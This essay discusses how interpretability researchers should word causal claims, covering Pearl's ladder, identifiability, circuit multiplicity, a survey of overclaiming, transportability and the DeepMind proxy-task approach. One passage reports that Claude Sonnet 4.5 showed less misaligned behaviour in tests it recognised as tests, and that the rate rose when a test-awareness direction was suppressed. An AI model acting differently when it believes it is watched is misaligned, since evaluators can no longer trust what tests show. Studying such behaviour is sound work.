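A researcher who has trained an accurate probe for politeness could write that politeness "can be read from" a model's activations, or that the model "encodes" politeness. Many readers will take the second wording to mean that the model uses this information, but the probe doesn't show that it does. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their wording based on which kind of causal question their evidence answers.

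### Three kinds of causal question

The framework comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a three-rung ladder. Suppose a language model writes replies to customers, and a researcher thinks one direction in its activations represents politeness. Let *a* be the direction's activation, *x* a customer's message, and *y* whether the reply is polite.

| Rung | Question | Quantity | Wording it supports |
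|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Are replies more often polite when the activation is high? | $P(y \mid a)$ | "Politeness can be read from this direction" |
| Intervention | Do replies become more polite when the researcher raises the activation? | $P(y \mid do(a))$ | "Raising the activation made replies more polite on the tested messages" |
| Counterfactual | Would this rude reply have been polite if the activation had been higher? | $y_{a}(x)$ for one message *x* | "On this message, a higher activation would have produced a polite reply" |

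The notation *do*(*a*) means that the researcher set the activation instead of letting the model produce it. Setting an activation can give a different result from observing it. If the model is polite to friendly customers and the direction only tracks how friendly the customer is, the activation will predict politeness, but raising it won't make the model more polite. More observations of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observations alone can't settle questions on the two higher rungs.

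An average effect also doesn't show whether a particular rude reply would have been polite if the researcher had raised the activation. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are polite normally, and 60 are polite with the activation raised. The change may have made 20 rude replies polite and left the rest alone, or it may have made all 60 rude replies polite and all 40 polite ones rude. The share of rude replies that would have been polite with the activation raised could therefore be anything from 33% to 100%.

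A researcher can often find out what a neural network would have done with a different activation by changing that activation and rerunning the same message with the same random choices. A headache doesn't allow this test, because nobody can both take and not take aspirin for it, to adapt an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a counterfactual also requires a model of what else determined the original outcome, so that those factors can stay fixed, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

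Caution seems most justified when the claim is about a concept. Rerunning a network with one activation changed shows what it would have written if that activation had been different. To learn what it would have written if it had been "less concerned with politeness", researchers first have to decide which other activations would also have been different. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when patching in transformers amounts to a counterfactual.

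### Why several accounts fit the same evidence

Even after a researcher chooses the right rung, the evidence may support more than one answer. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the steering experiment, it could be the average change in the share of polite replies to a stated population of messages when the researcher adds 4 to the activation. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the researcher can't tell apart with the available tests. An estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value. The researcher can then determine that value without knowing which hypothesis is true.

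For example, suppose every polite reply in the data is also formal. The direction might track politeness or formality, and the activations would be the same either way. If steering makes replies both more polite and more formal, that result also fits both hypotheses. The researcher can then identify the effect of steering on politeness, but not whether the direction represents politeness. To separate the two hypotheses, the researcher needs texts with one quality but not the other, such as a chatty thank-you note or a formal insult. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

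The problem is more severe for methods that work without labels. If *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder, then for any reversible transformation *A*,

$$D(E(h)) = (D\circ A^{-1})\big((A\circ E)(h)\big).$$

An autoencoder with one latent for politeness and another for length reconstructs activations exactly as well as one whose latents are the sum and difference of those two. The sparsity penalty in an SAE rules out many such mixtures, but the SAE may still merge two concepts, as happened with Arabic script and poetry.

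Joshi and colleagues describe a method with a stronger guarantee, *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, the method provably recovers each one, though not its scale or its position in the list. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, for example, the method can't separate the two. The guarantee covers only what the latents represent, so a researcher would still need interventions to show that the model uses those concepts.

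The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the task. A monitor that only classifies replies can use latents that mix several concepts, as long as a linear rule still separates the classes. Steering requires identifying at least the concept's subspace, and editing a single stored fact requires identifying the individual component.

In circuit research, the phrase "the circuit" often makes a claim ambiguous. It implies that no other set of heads would do, but an experiment may show only that changing one set changes the behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and the two-name task. The study specified 15,840 combinations of settings in advance, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a claim. A fixed rule turned each resulting circuit into a structured statement for a regulatory filing. Two combinations led to different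 statements 73.2% of the time.

Much of this disagreement concerned the size of the circuit. When Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statement, the figure dropped to 27.1%. But the circuits had a median overlap of only 4%, and their agreement in function was close to chance. The circuits for repeated sequences that Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia also had different connections, but those seemed to serve one mechanism. A researcher who finds one circuit for a new task can't tell from that circuit alone whether other circuits for the task would share its mechanism.

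### A survey of claim wording

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often published wording goes beyond its evidence. They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Probing counted as association, while patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. For the wording, "predicts" counted as association and "mediates" as intervention, while "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

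After excluding one purely conceptual claim, the researchers found a gap in 99 of the other 185 (53.5%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The 95% confidence interval for the share of claims with a gap, which allows for similarities between claims from the same paper, runs from about 44% to 63%. Gaps were as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts doesn't explain them.

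Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, annotated the claims. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. The check found no errors in 84% of those claims. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. This time, Opus 4.5 labeled 41.9% of claims as having gaps. Rates across the seven models ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large).

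The seven models' agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the wording's rung, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second score fell below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on how confident to be was only 0.11, so Opus 4.5's lower confidence on claims with larger gaps is weak evidence that those claims are harder to classify.

A bigger weakness is the rule for verbs. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read the information, but the survey counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. Hedging did not change the rung, so "may encode" counted the same. The paper's checklist for authors contradicts this rule by giving "X encodes Y" as an example of association, so a probing paper that uses this phrase has a gap of two rungs according to the survey and none according to the checklist. The checklist also lists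 interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the survey counted them as interventional evidence.

Joshi and colleagues also tried a milder change. They reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, which lowered the figure to 47.0%. They say the survey measures how readers could misunderstand the wording and shouldn't count as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The "roughly half" figure therefore depends on one set of rules and one annotator. The contradiction over "encodes" does support their broader point that the field has no agreed vocabulary for causal claims.

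In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers had a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers in the main audit had one, although six discussed some assumptions. The ten papers were selected deliberately, and one person classified them. In the second audit, two people checked 30 papers and also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention one.

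### When an effect carries over to new inputs

Even a carefully worded claim about an intervention applies only to the population of inputs on which the researcher tested it. *Transportability* is the study of when a causal effect found in one population also holds in another. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised it in causal inference, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to adopt it.

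In the simplest case, the effect differs between groups of inputs, and the new population contains the same groups in different proportions. If Δ*g* is the effect in group *g* and *p*\**g* is that group's share of the new population, the new average effect is

$$\Delta^* = \sum_g \Delta_g\, p^*_g.$$

Suppose steering along the politeness direction raises the share of polite replies by 30 percentage points for short messages and by 15 for long ones. Short messages make up 80% of the test set, so the average effect is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15, or 27 points. A company wants to use the same model and direction, but only 20% of its messages are short, so the predicted average effect is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15, or 18 points.

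This prediction requires every group in the new population to have appeared in the test, and the effect within each group to be the same in both places. The second condition can fail without any sign in the test data. Suppose the direction has no effect on replies to angry customers, but raises the politeness of replies to calm ones by 40 points for short messages and 20 points for long ones. A quarter of the test messages of each length were angry, so the average effects were 30 and 15 points. The second company handles complaints, and three quarters of its messages of each length are angry, so the effects there are only 10 and 5 points. Since 20% of its messages are short and 80% are long, the overall average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points, instead of the predicted 18.

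If the researcher had recorded anger as well as length, the same formula applied to four groups would have given the right answer. Without a record of anger, the best protection is to test the direction on a few hundred messages from the second company. The earlier estimates of the Arabic latent's precision on text with less Arabic depend on the same kind of assumption.

Joshi and colleagues say that failed attempts to edit a model's knowledge follow predictably from unexamined assumptions about transportability. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have made such predictions yet. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether the theory can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

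### Judging methods by their results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) are less concerned with identifying what a feature represents. Their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now judges its methods by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly, such as making future AI systems safe.

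The change came partly from their work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, but they couldn't say what the lower error was good for. They learned more when they tested whether SAE probes generalised better than ordinary ones, and found that they mostly did not.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example of success from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders did no better at this than simple steering.

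Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. The evidence therefore has to rule out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They regard this as a requirement of identifiability and see the poor transfer of SAE probes as an example of a failure to meet it.

Nanda and colleagues would accept the first part of this reply. They warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. But this doesn't mean researchers must identify what is happening inside the model. If a company tests a detector on a random sample of the messages it will monitor, the error rate on that sample is good evidence about the rest, whatever the detector represents. A test on new data also exposed the weakness of SAE probes. Joshi and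 colleagues acknowledge that using their framework to predict failures remains future work.

Nanda and colleagues expect future models to differ qualitatively from current ones, so applying a good result on today's models to future ones needs further argument. They recommend that researchers try to break their own results and test on other distributions. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to their post, objects that they don't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. This objection has more force when no sample from the target exists, as with future models. The advice from Nanda and colleagues helps with failures that researchers think to test for, but a theory of which assumptions matter could suggest others.

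The two approaches also support different wording. The result for Claude supports "subtracting this direction raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%", which may be all that an auditor needs. The claim "this direction represents the model's awareness of being tested" needs more evidence, such as a test showing that subtracting unrelated directions of the same length doesn't have a similar effect, since a large enough disturbance might make any model behave worse.

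### Rewriting one claim

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. The claim "the model encodes Arabic script in this latent" is too broad, and there is enough published evidence about the latent to show how to narrow it.

1. The first addition is the model and the unit: "One latent of a 4,096-latent SAE, trained on a one-layer transformer, encodes Arabic script." Readers can no longer assume that the claim covers larger models or other SAEs.
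2. The second is the inputs, including how common Arabic script is in them, because precision depends on it.
3. The third is the strength of the activation, with the precision at each level. These figures say what "encodes" left vague, so the verb can be replaced with "is active on".
4. The fourth is the evidence, both the automatic check for Arabic script and the ablation.
5. The last is the known exceptions, which matter to anyone who might treat an inactive latent as a sign that there is no Arabic.

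The full claim is then:

In one 4,096-latent SAE, trained on a one-layer transformer, a latent is active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens in text like the model's training data. In that text, it makes up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent at all and 98% of those that activate it above 5. These figures come from a program that recognises the script by its characters and miscounts some punctuation. Setting the latent to zero, at two levels of activation, made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The latent was inactive on the prefix "al-" in the sampled text, and usually inactive on the first part of a character that the tokeniser had split. The share of Arabic-script tokens that activate it above 5 is unknown.

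The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items: the estimand, the rung of the method, the rung of the claim, whether the two match, the alternatives that remain, the conditions that the researcher varied, and the range beyond which the claim doesn't apply. The rewritten claim covers most of these. It also gives the activation strength, error rates and exceptions, which aren't separate items on the checklist. It omits the remaining alternatives. Since the same SAE has other latents for Arabic, the claim should add that this latent may not be the only source of the model's Arabic predictions.

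Lin and Liu propose a different standard. An author should say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports a causal reading, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if one failed. One assumption behind the ablation result is that later layers don't compensate for the missing latent. This is easy to defend here because the model has only one layer, but it would need a test in a larger model. Another is that the SAE's latents match the model's own features. If that were false, the figures for this latent would still be correct, but we could learn less from them about how the model represents Arabic.

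In the draft guidelines in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend checking an SAE latent's recall and using interventions to find out whether absorption explains its misses. They also want an online platform where researchers can attach replications, negative results and corrections to a published claim. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third that later showed both were partly right. However, they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

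Hu and colleagues also prefer repeated revision to a fixed checklist, and they treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that later evidence can change. For example, a claim about the Arabic latent together with the latent that covers "al-" might have fewer exceptions, but its precision and recall would have to be measured separately.
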